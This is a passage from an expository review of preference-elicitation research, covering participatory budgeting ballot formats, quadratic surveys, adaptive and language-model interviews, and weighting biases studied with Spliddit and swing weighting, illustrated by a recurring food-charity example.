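A larger experiment, *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, replaced the island with an imaginary city. More than 1,800 people on the same website voted on projects from real budget elections, such as bicycle parking and laundry rooms in schools. Each person used one of the six formats on one of four lists, two with ten projects and two with twenty. Approval again took the least time, and people rated it easier than every other format except points. Ranking by value for money was again the slowest and the hardest.

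In the city study, the result for felt expressiveness was reversed, and participants rated approval the most expressive format, significantly ahead of points, threshold approval and value for money. Approval cannot actually be more expressive than points, because a person's approvals can be worked out from her points but not the other way round. The researchers suggest that participants may have confused expressiveness with ease, or not thought about other formats. The difference between the two designs fits the second explanation. Each participant in the city study had used only one format, while those who rated expressiveness in the island study also divided 100 points, half of them before they voted, so many had a more detailed format in mind.

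In another test of errors in the city study, participants answered simple questions about their own ballots after voting. On average, 58 of the 75 people in each group passed. Those who had ranked the projects did best. Those who had divided points did clearly worst, although they had rated the task as quite easy, so ratings of ease alone would not have revealed their poor performance.

When the same people try several formats, they tend to favour more detail. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, had 180 students in Zurich vote six times on the same 24 fictional projects. The formats were the following:

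- ticking any number of projects
- ticking five
- ranking five
- dividing five points
- dividing ten points
- choosing five projects and dividing ten points among them

The students found approval and ranking the easiest. They felt that ranking and dividing ten points captured their preferences best, and when asked which format a city should use, they clearly favoured ranking five projects. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) reports a much smaller survey, in which 27 students compared ranking with dividing points. They rated dividing points 7.63 out of ten for letting them express their preferences, compared with 6.06 for ranking, and three quarters preferred dividing points.

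These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they appear to. Ranking five favourites out of 24 takes far less work than ranking twenty projects, and ten points are easier to divide than a hundred. Students at two leading universities may also mind the extra work less than most residents would. Together, the experiments suggest that people like being able to give some detail about their favourites, but provide little support for asking them about every option.

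Comparing value for money may also be manageable when people compare only two projects at a time. In tests after official votes in Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* showed residents pairs of projects and asked which of the two would bring the community more benefit per dollar. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, whose own participants had to rank a whole list, reports that those residents found the comparisons less taxing than other formats.

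### Ballots in real city votes

People who are paid a few cents to imagine a city have little reason to care about the result. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) instead analyses votes from an online platform that local governments, mostly in the United States, have used for more than 150 budget processes. The official ballots in the data include 79 that used approval, 32 knapsack and 13 ranking.

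Voters took 2.6 seconds longer for each extra project on the ballot, but they did not abandon long ballots more often. In elections with knapsack ballots, voters took about 13 seconds longer than in those with approval ballots, with a wide margin of error, and the share who abandoned the ballot was about four percentage points higher. That could be because knapsack voting is harder, or because cities that try an unusual ballot advertise more widely and attract less committed voters.

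Random assignment would settle the matter, but the platform has rarely used it. Some cities let the researchers offer voters a second ballot for research after the official vote, and in a few elections a random draw decided its format. In those elections, knapsack ballots took longer than rankings, but fewer people abandoned them. Many of these voters had just used an approval ballot, which looks almost the same as the ranking screen, so they may have been confused to see what looked like the same ballot again. Gelauff and Goel leave open whether knapsack voting drives people away.

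The second ballots also show what the same person chooses in each format. In 13 of 17 elections, voters picked significantly more expensive projects on average with approval than with knapsack, and in two they picked cheaper ones. The average difference was about 4% of the city's budget per project.

Part of this difference would arise even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a voter has a budget of $100 and ranks project A ($70) first, B ($50) second and C ($30) third. If she may approve two projects, she ticks A and B, which cost $60 on average. With a knapsack ballot she takes A, cannot afford B, and adds C, for an average of $50. Gelauff and Goel measured this effect by deriving approval and knapsack ballots from people's rankings. In most elections, the approval ballots still contained more expensive projects than the knapsack ballots.

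Results from eight elections bear on the common theoretical assumption that a person's utilities stay the same whichever ballot she fills in. Voters both ranked the projects and filled in a knapsack ballot on a screen with a bar showing how much money was left. In six elections, the projects they chose on the knapsack ballot were significantly cheaper than those that followed from their rankings. The budget limit was the same in both cases, so seeing the costs and the bar seems to have changed what people chose. The effect came mostly from the cheaper projects on their lists. Gelauff and Goel note that officials face the same budget pressure and that one can see it as desirable. A city may therefore prefer the knapsack ballot if it wants residents to think like officials, but may not if it wants to know what they would like before they think about money.

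The effect of the ballot format on which projects win also depends on how the city counts the votes. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* compared two counting rules. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, and under this rule the winners often changed with the format. The *method of equal shares* gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together. Under this rule, nearly the same projects won with all six formats, so a decision-maker who adopts it can choose a ballot mainly for ease of use. However, expensive projects rarely won under equal shares, possibly because of how the researchers turned ballots into utilities.

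### Ranking a few options at a time

Another way to reduce the burden of a long list is to give each person only part of it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) divided lists of 36 items into overlapping sets of five and tested nine formats on 432 people. Depending on the format, participants named the top item, ticked the top two or three, or ranked all five. In most formats they also predicted how other people would answer.

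*Surprisingly popular* voting uses the predictions to favour an answer that more people give than expected. Asked whether São Paulo is the capital of Brazil, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know better say no but expect to be outvoted. "No" then gets more votes than people predicted, so the method picks it even if most people said yes.

After each block of questions, participants rated how difficult it was and how much information they could convey. Most found every format easy, and they rated the formats as similarly expressive. Only one format took significantly longer, in which people ticked three items and then ranked the items by how they thought others would answer. So with five options on the screen, it seems to matter little to people whether they tick or rank.

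The extra detail also added little accuracy. With the better of two ways of combining the answers, ticking two items and predicting two was about as accurate as ranking all five twice. Accuracy here meant matching facts, because participants were ordering countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. There is no factual answer to who should get a donated kidney, so the study is evidence about the effort of ranking five things but not about how well a short list captures someone's values. Weighing up five patients is also likely to be harder than guessing which of five films earned most.

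### Quadratic surveys

When people divide points, every point counts the same, so someone who wants as much influence as possible on one issue can put all their points there. In a *quadratic survey*, participants get a budget of credits, and casting k votes for an option uses k² credits, so each additional vote uses more credits than the last. Participants can usually also vote against an option at the same rate.

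| Votes for one option | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Suppose the food charity gives Ana 100 credits and asks how much each feature should count. If she spends them all on a short drive, she gets ten votes for it. If she spreads them evenly over four features, she gets five votes for each, twenty in all. She can therefore express a strong opinion about one feature, but only by casting fewer votes overall.

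The square is there to make votes proportional to strength of preference. Suppose each vote for feature j is worth vⱼ to a participant and a credit is worth λ. She gains most by choosing the number of votes kⱼ that maximises

vⱼkⱼ − λkⱼ²

which gives kⱼ = vⱼ/(2λ). If she cares twice as much about one feature as about another, she buys twice as many votes for it. Ana's weights of 40, 40 and 20 become six votes for a short drive, six for poverty and three for a long wait, at a cost of 36 + 36 + 9 = 81 credits. She has 19 left over. Another vote for the drive would cost 13, and two more for the wait would cost 16, but either purchase would disturb the proportions. The derivation also assumes that she knows her preferences in advance and treats credits as something worth saving, although they have no use outside the survey.

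This arithmetic is a burden, especially with many options. *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a two-step interface meant to reduce it. Participants first sort the options into those they lean towards, those they lean against and those they feel neutral about, then vote with the options grouped that way. In a laboratory experiment on dividing public resources, some participants used this interface and others used a plain list, with either 6 or 24 options.

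People who used the two-step sorting interface spent longer on each option. But they moved shorter distances through the list between changes to their votes, and the researchers observed that their effort had shifted from operating the survey to working out what they wanted. The researchers see this as deeper engagement, which might stop people from settling for rough answers in a long survey. If they are right, response time is an ambiguous measure, because the extra time treated as a sign of difficulty in the budget experiments may be a sign of thought here. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the slower answers are also better, for example whether people give the same answers a week later.

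### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

In the experiments so far, every participant using a given format filled in the same kind of form. A computer can instead choose each question based on earlier answers, so that people do not spend time on comparisons whose results it could have predicted. Computer scientists call this *active learning*.

If the weights on Ana's three features come in steps of 10 and add up to 100, there are 66 possible sets of weights, including all 100 for the drive and all 100 for the wait.

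1. The computer looks for the comparison that divides the 66 sets most evenly. Shelter against club is the best, because 24 sets favour the shelter and 42 the club. Pantry against shelter would divide them 12 to 54.
2. Ana chooses the shelter, so 24 sets remain.
3. The computer looks again. Among the 24, pantry against shelter is now the most even comparison, with 11 sets on one side and 13 on the other.
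4. Ana chooses the shelter again, and 13 sets remain.
5. All 13 put the shelter first, so the computer can stop.

Ana's answers to two questions are enough to work out where she would send tonight's loaves, but not what her weights are. The computer would need to ask more questions to predict her decisions about other organisations. How soon it can stop asking depends on what the decision-maker wants to know.

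In this simple version, one slip is fatal. If Ana clicks on the wrong organisation, the computer discards her true weights and never considers them again. Practical methods leave room for error. When someone prefers x to y, they keep all weights for which

u(x) − u(y) ≥ −ε

where ε is an allowance for a mistaken answer, and they limit how large all the allowances together may be.

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested a method of this kind on the question of which patients should get scarce critical care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. They generated 25 policies that ranked patients by age and waiting time, and used British data from spring and summer 2020 to simulate what each would have achieved. Participants compared policies by the years of life saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of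 survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

Their method looks for a policy that is good under all the weights still possible, rather than trying to narrow the weights as much as possible. It picks the question whose least useful answer would help most with this. Before Ana has answered anything, the shelter could score as little as 0.20. After her first answer, it scores at least 0.53 under every remaining set of weights, and a method of this type aims to raise that guaranteed score.

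Each participant answered ten questions chosen in this way and ten chosen at random, with no option for either set to end early. Half the participants started with each set, and all of them solved three puzzles in between to clear their minds. The computer used each set of answers to recommend a policy, and the participant then compared the two recommendations without knowing which set had produced which. The researchers had worked out the best next question in advance for almost 30,000 possible sequences of answers, so nobody had to wait for a calculation.

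After the researchers removed careless respondents, 193 people remained. In the final comparison, 38 of them were indifferent, some because the two recommendations were the same policy. Of the other 155, 94 preferred the policy based on the adaptive questions and 61 preferred the one based on random questions. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, but the gain is modest, since about two in five of those with a preference would have been better served by random questions.

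Johnston and colleagues let participants judge the recommendations, so they did not have to assume that anyone's true utilities were known. The researchers do not claim that the winning policy was anyone's favourite among the 25. Participants may also have answered hastily, since they finished in 6.5 minutes on average, which left less than 20 seconds for each comparison of two policies with 14 figures apiece. Some probably looked at only a few figures. The researchers also did not show participants two of the 16 features that the computer used, both measures of inequality between age groups, because they thought them too hard to interpret.

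### When preferences change or the model is wrong

Adaptive methods rely on each answer more heavily than a random survey does, because each answer also determines the next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated what happens when the answers are misleading. They created artificial participants with known weights, asked each of them up to 50 questions, and checked how well the estimated weights predicted their choices in 1,000 new comparisons. They tested two adaptive methods. One selects the pairs for which the participant's choice is hardest to predict from the current estimate. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks the probability of different preferences and selects the question expected to give the most information about them.

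In one set of simulations, the participants changed their minds partway through. Some began by weighing every feature and later considered only one. Others started with one feature and later weighed them all, or switched to entirely new weights. People who are new to a subject might change in any of these ways as they get used to the questions.

With five features, the Bayesian method usually outperformed random questions again within 10 to 20 further answers. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. The early questions had refined weights that no longer applied, and the old answers still partly determined which questions came next.

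A second set of simulations tested participants whose opinions the linear model cannot express. Some followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to patients over 50 whatever their exact age. Others let one feature change the importance of another, or used information the computer did not have. The adaptive methods kept their advantage when only a few features interacted or were missing, but the advantage shrank as the mismatch grew. For participants who followed if-then rules about a small number of features, the adaptive methods did no better than random questions, or did worse.

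The harm from inconsistent answers depended on why people were inconsistent. When they had fixed weights and erred mostly on close calls, as in the random utility model, the Bayesian method still did better than random questions, even if the errors were large. But the weights themselves might vary from one question to the next, for example if a participant thought about children in one comparison and waiting time in another. In that case, both adaptive methods lost nearly all their advantage.

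Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies, such as giving less weight to early answers or letting the model include interactions between features. Most of these require the decision-maker to know in advance what kind of problem to expect. The simulations can't show how common each problem is, because the researchers decided how and when the artificial participants would change. They also don't contradict the COVID-19 trial, whose participants answered only ten adaptive questions in a few minutes and had little time to change their minds. The trial's aim was to recommend one of 25 policies, which takes less precision than predicting a thousand new choices.

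A decision-maker could mix some random questions into an adaptive survey to test whether the fitted weights also predict answers to questions the computer did not pick. Repeating an early question near the end would reveal some changes of mind. Both checks take up some of the time that adaptive questioning saves.

### Interviews by language models

All of these methods can only ask about features that somebody has put on a list. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues instead had a language model interview people in ordinary text. The model asked open questions, asked yes/no questions or made up borderline cases for the person to judge, and it chose each question based on the earlier answers. The interviews covered a moral question (when, if ever, it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread), reading recommendations, and which email addresses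 a website should accept. For comparison, other participants wrote instructions for the model or labelled examples.

To measure accuracy, the researchers asked participants to judge new cases and had a language model predict their answers from the interview. The score was the increase in the probability the model gave to their real answers, compared with its estimate before the interview. The comparison matters because a model can predict many answers without an interview, using only what most people think about stealing bread.

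By this measure, the interviews were often more informative than the instructions or labels that people produced on their own. Participants also reported that the interviews took less effort and that the questions raised points they had not thought of. Raising new points is useful if it helps people form a considered opinion, but it also gives the interviewer influence. A model that keeps bringing up hungry children may get different answers from one that keeps bringing up shopkeepers.

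Later work has tried to combine interviews with adaptive questioning. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the features and phrase the questions, and a statistical method to track the weights and select each question. In its experiments with users, the combination did better than either part alone. It would let Ana add the shelter's missing freezer to the list of features, but it would still represent her preferences as weights, with the limits that weights have.

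The study of assistive robots for people with paralysis and Li and colleagues' interviews both offer encouraging evidence on how much effort free text takes, but they compare it with demanding alternatives: writing instructions, labelling examples, or working through many pairs. Neither compares it with ticking five projects on a list, which took the island participants 45 seconds. Typing is also harder for some people than for others, which an average effort rating can hide.

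Whether free text is more expressive in practice depends on how much of it affects the decision. If the charity wants a rule it can inspect and apply to every delivery, a language model might turn "hot food should go wherever is nearest" into the weighted goal that takes off 10 points when the food is hot and the drive is over 15 minutes. That goal works for the pantry, the shelter and the club.

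Now suppose that only two other places are open. One is 18 minutes away in a neighbourhood with 10% poverty, and the other is 25 minutes away in one with 45% poverty. Both received food last week. Under Ana's goals, each gets 4 points for a drive of less than 30 minutes and loses 10 because the food is hot and the drive is longer than 15 minutes. The farther place gets another 4 points for poverty, so it wins with −2 points against −6, although Ana said that the nearest should get the food. The interview recorded her wish correctly, but the 15-minute cut-off, which she never mentioned, introduced the error.

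A model can also fill gaps in what a participant says. If Ana says nothing about how long organisations have waited, a complete rule still needs a weight for it, and the model may base that weight on what a typical person would probably say. Ana would then seem to hold an opinion that nobody asked her about. This makes participants look more alike than they are, which is especially unhelpful to a decision-maker who wants to find out where they differ.

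The charity could skip the rule and let a language model decide each delivery directly from the interview. That avoids a fixed cut-off, but the model still has to interpret the text, and its interpretation may change from one evening to the next. It may also fail to use some of the text, as the language models in the heart-transplant study may have done.

Reading the finished rule back to Ana would help only if she noticed what was wrong with the 15 minutes. She may find it easier to judge the rule's decisions on a few new deliveries. The charity would have to choose those deliveries carefully, because the faulty rule would score well on a test made up mostly of bread deliveries, or of hot meals when the pantry was open.

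## Laboratory studies of how people put numbers on priorities

In the imaginary-city experiment, the people who divided points found the task quite easy but did worst when tested on their ballots. To find out how people arrive at such numbers, some researchers have interviewed participants right after they entered their answers. Others have changed the question slightly and checked whether the numbers changed as they should.

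### Dividing rent, chores and snacks

Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, studied people using Spliddit, a free website that divides things among the members of a group. Its methods come with mathematical guarantees. The rent calculator, for example, is guaranteed to produce a division in which nobody would rather have someone else's room at that person's rent. This guarantee holds only if the numbers people enter describe what they want.

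In their first study, 55 people worked in 20 groups of two to five. Few of them knew each other. Each group did one of four tasks.

| Task | What each participant entered |
|---|---|
| Rent for an imaginary shared flat | The most they would pay for each room, adding up to the total rent |
| Weekly chores in an imaginary flat | Which they preferred, a "baseline" chore or another one, and how many times they would do the preferred chore instead of the other |
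| Real snacks | Points for each snack, adding up to 1,000 |
| Credit for a guessing game with a $10 prize | A percentage for each of the other players, adding up to 100 |

The groups then saw the result, and each person rated its fairness from 1 to 7 and gave an interview. The average rating was 5.04 for people's own results and 4.95 for the group's. Thirty per cent rated their own result 4 or below, and 36% rated the group's that low. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, some of these people were neutral rather than unhappy.

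About two thirds of the participants thought a fair division had to be even, for example in the number of snacks or their price, and many held to this even when everyone had got what they asked for. More accurate points would not have resolved these complaints, because there was no screen where participants could say how the group wanted to divide things.

### Shortcuts, tactics and favours

All the participants used some shortcut to turn their likes and dislikes into numbers. Some ranked the options and then assigned numbers in proportion. Others split the total evenly and then moved points towards the options they liked. Psychologists call this second shortcut *anchoring and adjustment*, in which a person starts from an available number and adjusts it, often not far enough. Lee and Baykal don't report how many people used each shortcut.

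The chores screen also gave participants an anchor, a baseline chore that Spliddit picked at random and had them compare with every other chore. If a participant detested the baseline chore, that feeling affected every answer. One participant who hated dishwashing never chose it, and another complained of always having to compare dishwashing with something.

Some people also used an extreme number to express a strong dislike. They might say they would rather cook ten times than dust once, where someone else would say twice. Lee and Baykal found that such answers skewed the division for the whole group. Suppose two flatmates have to cook seven meals and dust once. Both find dusting as bad as cooking two meals, but one enters 2 and the other enters 10. A simple rule gives the dusting to whoever entered the lower number, then divides the cooking so that each does an equal share of the work by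 their own numbers. The flatmate who entered 2 dusts and cooks about one meal, and the other cooks about six. Each does 35% of the work by the numbers they entered, but the one who entered 10 does 65% of it by how they really feel about the chores.

All these people were trying to describe what they wanted. Others entered numbers as a tactic, to improve their chances of getting a favourite or to avoid competing for something popular. This did not always work, because the result also depended on what everyone else entered. Still others were willing to give way to people with stronger feelings, less money or a good reason, but Spliddit collected everyone's answers separately, so they had to guess who those people were.

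Someone who puts all 1,000 points on the chocolate may want nothing else, may be bidding high to secure it, or may be leaving the crisps for the others, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone. The remedies also differ, since a better screen could reduce anchoring but would not stop tactical answers.

Spliddit also gave everyone the same number of points, as most of the theory of distortion does. Some participants said they had no strong preferences, or would have asked for less if someone else had cared more, but they had no way to enter this.

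### The range error and swing weighting

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several features, have studied errors in how people weight those features since the 1970s. One of the best documented is the *range error*, in which people weight a feature by its general importance instead of by how much the difference between its worst and best levels matters. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) illustrates the error with a car buyer who cares mostly about price.

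| | Importance | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7 | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.1 | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance, out of 10 | 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style, out of 10 | 0.1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

If each feature is scored from 0 for the worst car to 1 for the best, the Cavalier scores 0.70, the Saturn 0.41 and the Accord 0.30. The Cavalier wins because it costs $200 less than the Accord, though the Accord is better in every other respect. The buyer was thinking of price in general, but the formula applied the weight of 0.7 to a difference of $200.

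With *swing weighting*, the buyer judges the gaps themselves:

1. She imagines a car that is as bad as the worst on the list in every way. It costs $16,100, does 22 miles per gallon, and scores 5 for performance and 4 for style.
2. She decides which single feature she would most like to raise to the best value on the list. Say she picks performance, from 5 to 8. This swing gets 100 points.
3. She compares the other swings with it. Raising style from 4 to 7 would please her just as much, so it also gets 100. Going from 22 to 26 miles per gallon gets 67, and saving $200 gets 58.
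4. She divides each number by the total of 325. Performance and style have weights of 0.31 each, fuel economy 0.21 and price 0.18.

The Accord now scores 0.82, the Saturn 0.24 and the Cavalier 0.18. The weights match, to within rounding, those Monat calculates for a buyer who fully accounts for the ranges.

In practice, people adjust their weights only partly when the range changes. Researchers measure this with an index that is 1 when weights change fully in line with the range and 0 when they don't change at all. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) describes two experiments. People who rated importance directly ignored the range. Those who used swing weighting, or who said how much of one feature they would trade for another, took some account of it, but less than the theory requires. Monat gives Fischer's results as 0.12 for direct ratings,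 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) also found too little adjustment, with an average index of 0.34.

At an index of 0.62, the car buyer's weight for price falls from 0.70 to 0.51, when it should fall to 0.18. The Cavalier still wins, by 0.51 to 0.49. Monat designed the example to produce the wrong choice by giving a heavy weight to a feature on which the cars barely differ, and accepts that in many cases adjusting the weights too little doesn't change the decision.

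Trade-off questions come closest to the theory, but in Fischer's experiments they produced a larger weight for the most important feature than the other methods did. People may also dislike them. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, cite a study in which users were less willing to accept a decision aid that forced them to make explicit trade-offs.

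Monat reports that Weber and Borcherding (1993) concluded, in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*, that analysts should avoid methods based on judgements of importance. Monat would instead keep those judgements and change the scale. For televisions priced between $5,050 and $5,200, a buyer might score $6,000 as 0 and $4,000 as 10. The televisions then score between 4.0 and 4.75, so a small difference in price stays small even when price has a large weight.

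A fixed scale is especially useful for an algorithm whose options keep changing. If the charity rescaled drive times to fit each evening's options, then on a night when the only open places were 20 and 22 minutes away, the two-minute difference would count as much as the 40-minute difference Ana had in mind. With a fixed scale, the charity could keep using her weights, provided she knew the ends of the scale when she gave them.

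### Splitting a feature and drifting towards equal weights

The length of the list also affects weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied how splitting an objective into more detailed ones changes the weights people assign. Such experiments suggest that people give an objective more total weight when it is listed as two.

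Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), explain this by anchoring. In their model, people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Suppose Ana's real weights are 40 for a short drive, 40 for poverty and 20 for a long wait, but she moves only halfway to them from equal weights. With three features, she starts from 33 each and gives the drive 37. The charity then splits the drive into fuel and the driver's time, which matter to her equally. She now starts from 25 each and moves halfway to her real weight of 20 for each half, so she gives each 22.5. The drive now has 45 points in total, although she cares about it no more than before.

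Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model on employees of an electric utility, who weighted the environmental and economic features of plans for expanding the power system. Each employee weighted the features twice, once with them grouped under headings and once without. The differences between the two sets of weights fitted the model, which the researchers then used to estimate what the weights would have been without the bias.

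*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which splitting a feature could reduce its weight as well as increase it. The paper suggests that people's numbers mainly reflect how they rank the features, and only partly how strongly they feel about them. This resembles the shortcut of ranking first. Someone who always weights three features 3:2:1 gives her favourite half the total. If the charity splits that favourite in two and she ranks the halves last in a list of four, weights of 4:3:2:1 give them only 30% together. If she ranks them second and third, they still get 50%.

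In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warn against inferring individual errors from group averages. If half the participants weight two features 80 to 20 and the other half weight them 20 to 80, the average is 50 to 50, although nobody weighted them equally. The same caution applies when a decision-maker averages people's weights to get a common set, as in the heart-transplant study.

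These findings complicate making a preference language more expressive. Giving separate weights to a patient's first, second and third dependent lets participants say more, but it may also increase the total weight of dependents because they now take up three lines of the form. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the result without intending to.

### Declining to give a weight

Some participants object to the question. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, used swing weighting to compare 691 possible ways of supplying Ruhr University Bochum in Germany with carbon-free energy. They first interviewed stakeholders to find out which objectives mattered, and arrived at eleven. They then asked eleven stakeholders to weight those objectives, counting a pair who answered jointly as one.

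One stakeholder with long professional experience in the field declined to weight the environmental objectives, finding it difficult to state general preferences using the chosen measures, an energy factor and a land-use score. This person apparently knew too much to answer the question, whereas designers usually worry that people know too little. Yet when Bergup and colleagues discuss the rankings, they describe this person as giving relatively low weight to environmental sustainability. Each person's weights had to add up to 1, so leaving some blank increased the others and made the refusal look like a stated preference.

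Another stakeholder gave energy diversity a weight of zero. A zero in the formula means that a feature makes no difference, but this person thought more diversity could be harmful, because running more kinds of equipment takes more staff. The method doesn't allow negative weights.

Most of the stakeholders also rejected the idea that a good result on one objective can fully make up for a bad result on another, which any weighted sum assumes. Bergup and colleagues therefore used a different formula:

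V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + … + wₙvₙ^γ)^(1/γ)

Each v is a score between 0 and 1 for one objective, and γ controls how far good scores can offset bad ones. At γ = 1, the formula is the ordinary weighted sum. With two equally weighted objectives, an option that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other gets 0.5 from the ordinary sum, the same as an option that scores 0.5 on both. At γ = 0.2, the value the researchers used, the first option drops to 0.03 and the second stays at 0.5. The weights are the same in both calculations, so even accurate weights don't fully describe what someone wants.

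### Talking it over and changing the result

In their second study, Lee and Baykal compared Spliddit with ordinary discussion. They told 103 people in 33 groups to get a kitchen ready for a party, which involved jobs such as washing eleven dishes, mopping the floor and sorting 80 scattered academic papers. Sixteen groups divided the jobs with Spliddit, and 17 had up to ten minutes to divide them by discussion, after which everyone did the jobs.

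People who had talked rated the fairness of their own share 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.76 for those who had used Spliddit. They also thought the division fairer for the group, but the size of that difference is uncertain because the paper reports an average of 4 for the Spliddit groups with a standard error of 4.31, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7. The accompanying statistical test still clearly shows higher ratings for discussion.

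Discussion differs from Spliddit in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the use of numbers alone. In discussion, people heard what the others wanted, could volunteer for a job, and tended to assume that anyone who had volunteered was content. About a quarter made compromises, such as washing the dishes because nobody else would. Discussion also gave some people more influence than others, and one participant who took the lead got first pick of the jobs. When judging the group's result, people who described themselves as influential in groups saw a larger advantage for discussion. In the first study, about a quarter of participants had valued Spliddit for sparing them an awkward conversation.

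Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, combined the two approaches. In 23 groups, 71 people used Spliddit to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. The researchers then explained how the algorithm worked and showed a table of everyone's points and who had received what. Next, participants could try out other divisions by clicking on the table, first alone and then together as a group. They rated fairness at each stage. Averages for all 71 people follow from the figures in the paper:

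| | After Spliddit's division | After the explanation | After adjusting and talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Group's result | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

After the explanation, people who had been dissatisfied with their own result became less so, while those who had been satisfied became less satisfied. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time. That tendency doesn't explain the later rise in satisfaction as easily, because ratings rose among both sets of people. Only five of the 23 groups changed the division. Some participants had tried to improve on it and couldn't, and many said that talking had helped them understand what the others wanted. But every group went through the same stages in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of adjusting the table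 from the effect of talking.

The table also showed that some people had spread their points out, while others had put them all on one or two items. Spliddit multiplies together the points each person gave to the items they would receive, and chooses the division with the highest product. Suppose two people both like chocolate slightly more than crisps or lemonade. One enters 400, 300 and 300, and the other 1,000, 0 and 0. The highest product is 1,000 × 600, so the second person gets the chocolate and the first gets the rest. One participant objected that a difference in strategy should not change the result so much.

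Some people found the points hard to argue with once they were on the screen. In one group, a participant wanted to give her only item to someone who valued it more, and the other person agreed. A third participant pointed out that this would sharply reduce the giver's score, and the group kept the original division. Another participant was unhappy with what she received but found it hard to say so because her own points ranked it second. Twelve people blamed poor results on how they or others had entered their points. If people had used a rough shortcut to choose their points, they were holding themselves to numbers that may never have reflected their preferences well.

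### Translating priorities or building them

People may struggle to put numbers on their priorities because they know what they want but can't express it that way. Or they may work out what they want only as they answer, an idea known as *constructed preferences*. Pommeranz and colleagues treat both as problems for designers. If people only have trouble expressing their priorities, a better form should bring out the ones they already had. If they construct their preferences as they answer, there may be no earlier weights to recover, and the form helps shape the answer.

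Several findings fit the translation account. The participant who hated dishwashing had a clear opinion before seeing the screen. Monat describes experiments by Beattie and Baron in which the range did not affect people's weights in five of six cases. Beattie and Baron took this as a sign that people have "true weights" that they carry from one situation to another. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight features of apartments and of sites for a natural gas plant, and likewise suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind. On this view, the car buyer has a stable opinion about ordinary differences in price, and the formula misapplies it.

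An experiment by Pommeranz and colleagues supports this. They had 32 people, mostly students and researchers in information technology, enter their preferences about holidays in eight ways. The holidays differed in location, accommodation and type. In one task, participants changed one feature of a holiday at a time until they found their favourite, then did the same to find their least favourite. For about a third of them, the best and worst holidays had a feature in common, such as camping. Separate weights for each feature can't produce this unless the person is indifferent to that feature, so a list of weights might not have captured what these people wanted, even though they could recognise it.

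Other findings favour the view that people construct their preferences. In Beattie and Baron's sixth experiment, participants judged leadership and interpersonal skills on invented scales that they could not relate to anything they knew. This time the range strongly affected their weights, presumably because they had little else to go on. Pommeranz and colleagues describe research by Simon and others in which people, while still deciding, came to value the features of the option they chose more and those of the rejected options less. In the snack study, one participant decided that another should have an item after hearing that she wanted it for a flight. This preference was formed from new information, so a better points screen could not have recovered it.

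Some evidence fits both the idea that people build a different preference for each task and the idea that different tasks distort the same preference in different ways. For example, people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose between two options than when they adjust one option until it is as good as the other.

Much of this probably depends on how familiar the subject is. Most people know whether they like chocolate, but few have a settled view on how to weigh a land-use score against maintenance costs. A decision-maker can concentrate on the form when the subject is familiar. When it is unfamiliar, participants also need information and time to think, and their answers are likely to depend partly on how the question was asked.

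### When a shortcut is good enough

Inaccurate weights do not necessarily lead to a bad decision, because small errors mostly change decisions between options that are close anyway. If Ana starts from equal weights and moves halfway to her real ones, the club scores 0.63 and the shelter 0.60. She would have to move a little over 70% of the way for the shelter, her real favourite, to win. But she loses little by the mistake, because under her real weights the shelter scores 0.64 and the club 0.60. The loaves never go to the pantry, which she likes much less, however little she adjusts.

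She would have done better to rank her priorities before weighting them. If she ranks the drive and poverty joint first and converts the ranking into weights of about 42, 42 and 17, the shelter wins by 0.66 to 0.58.

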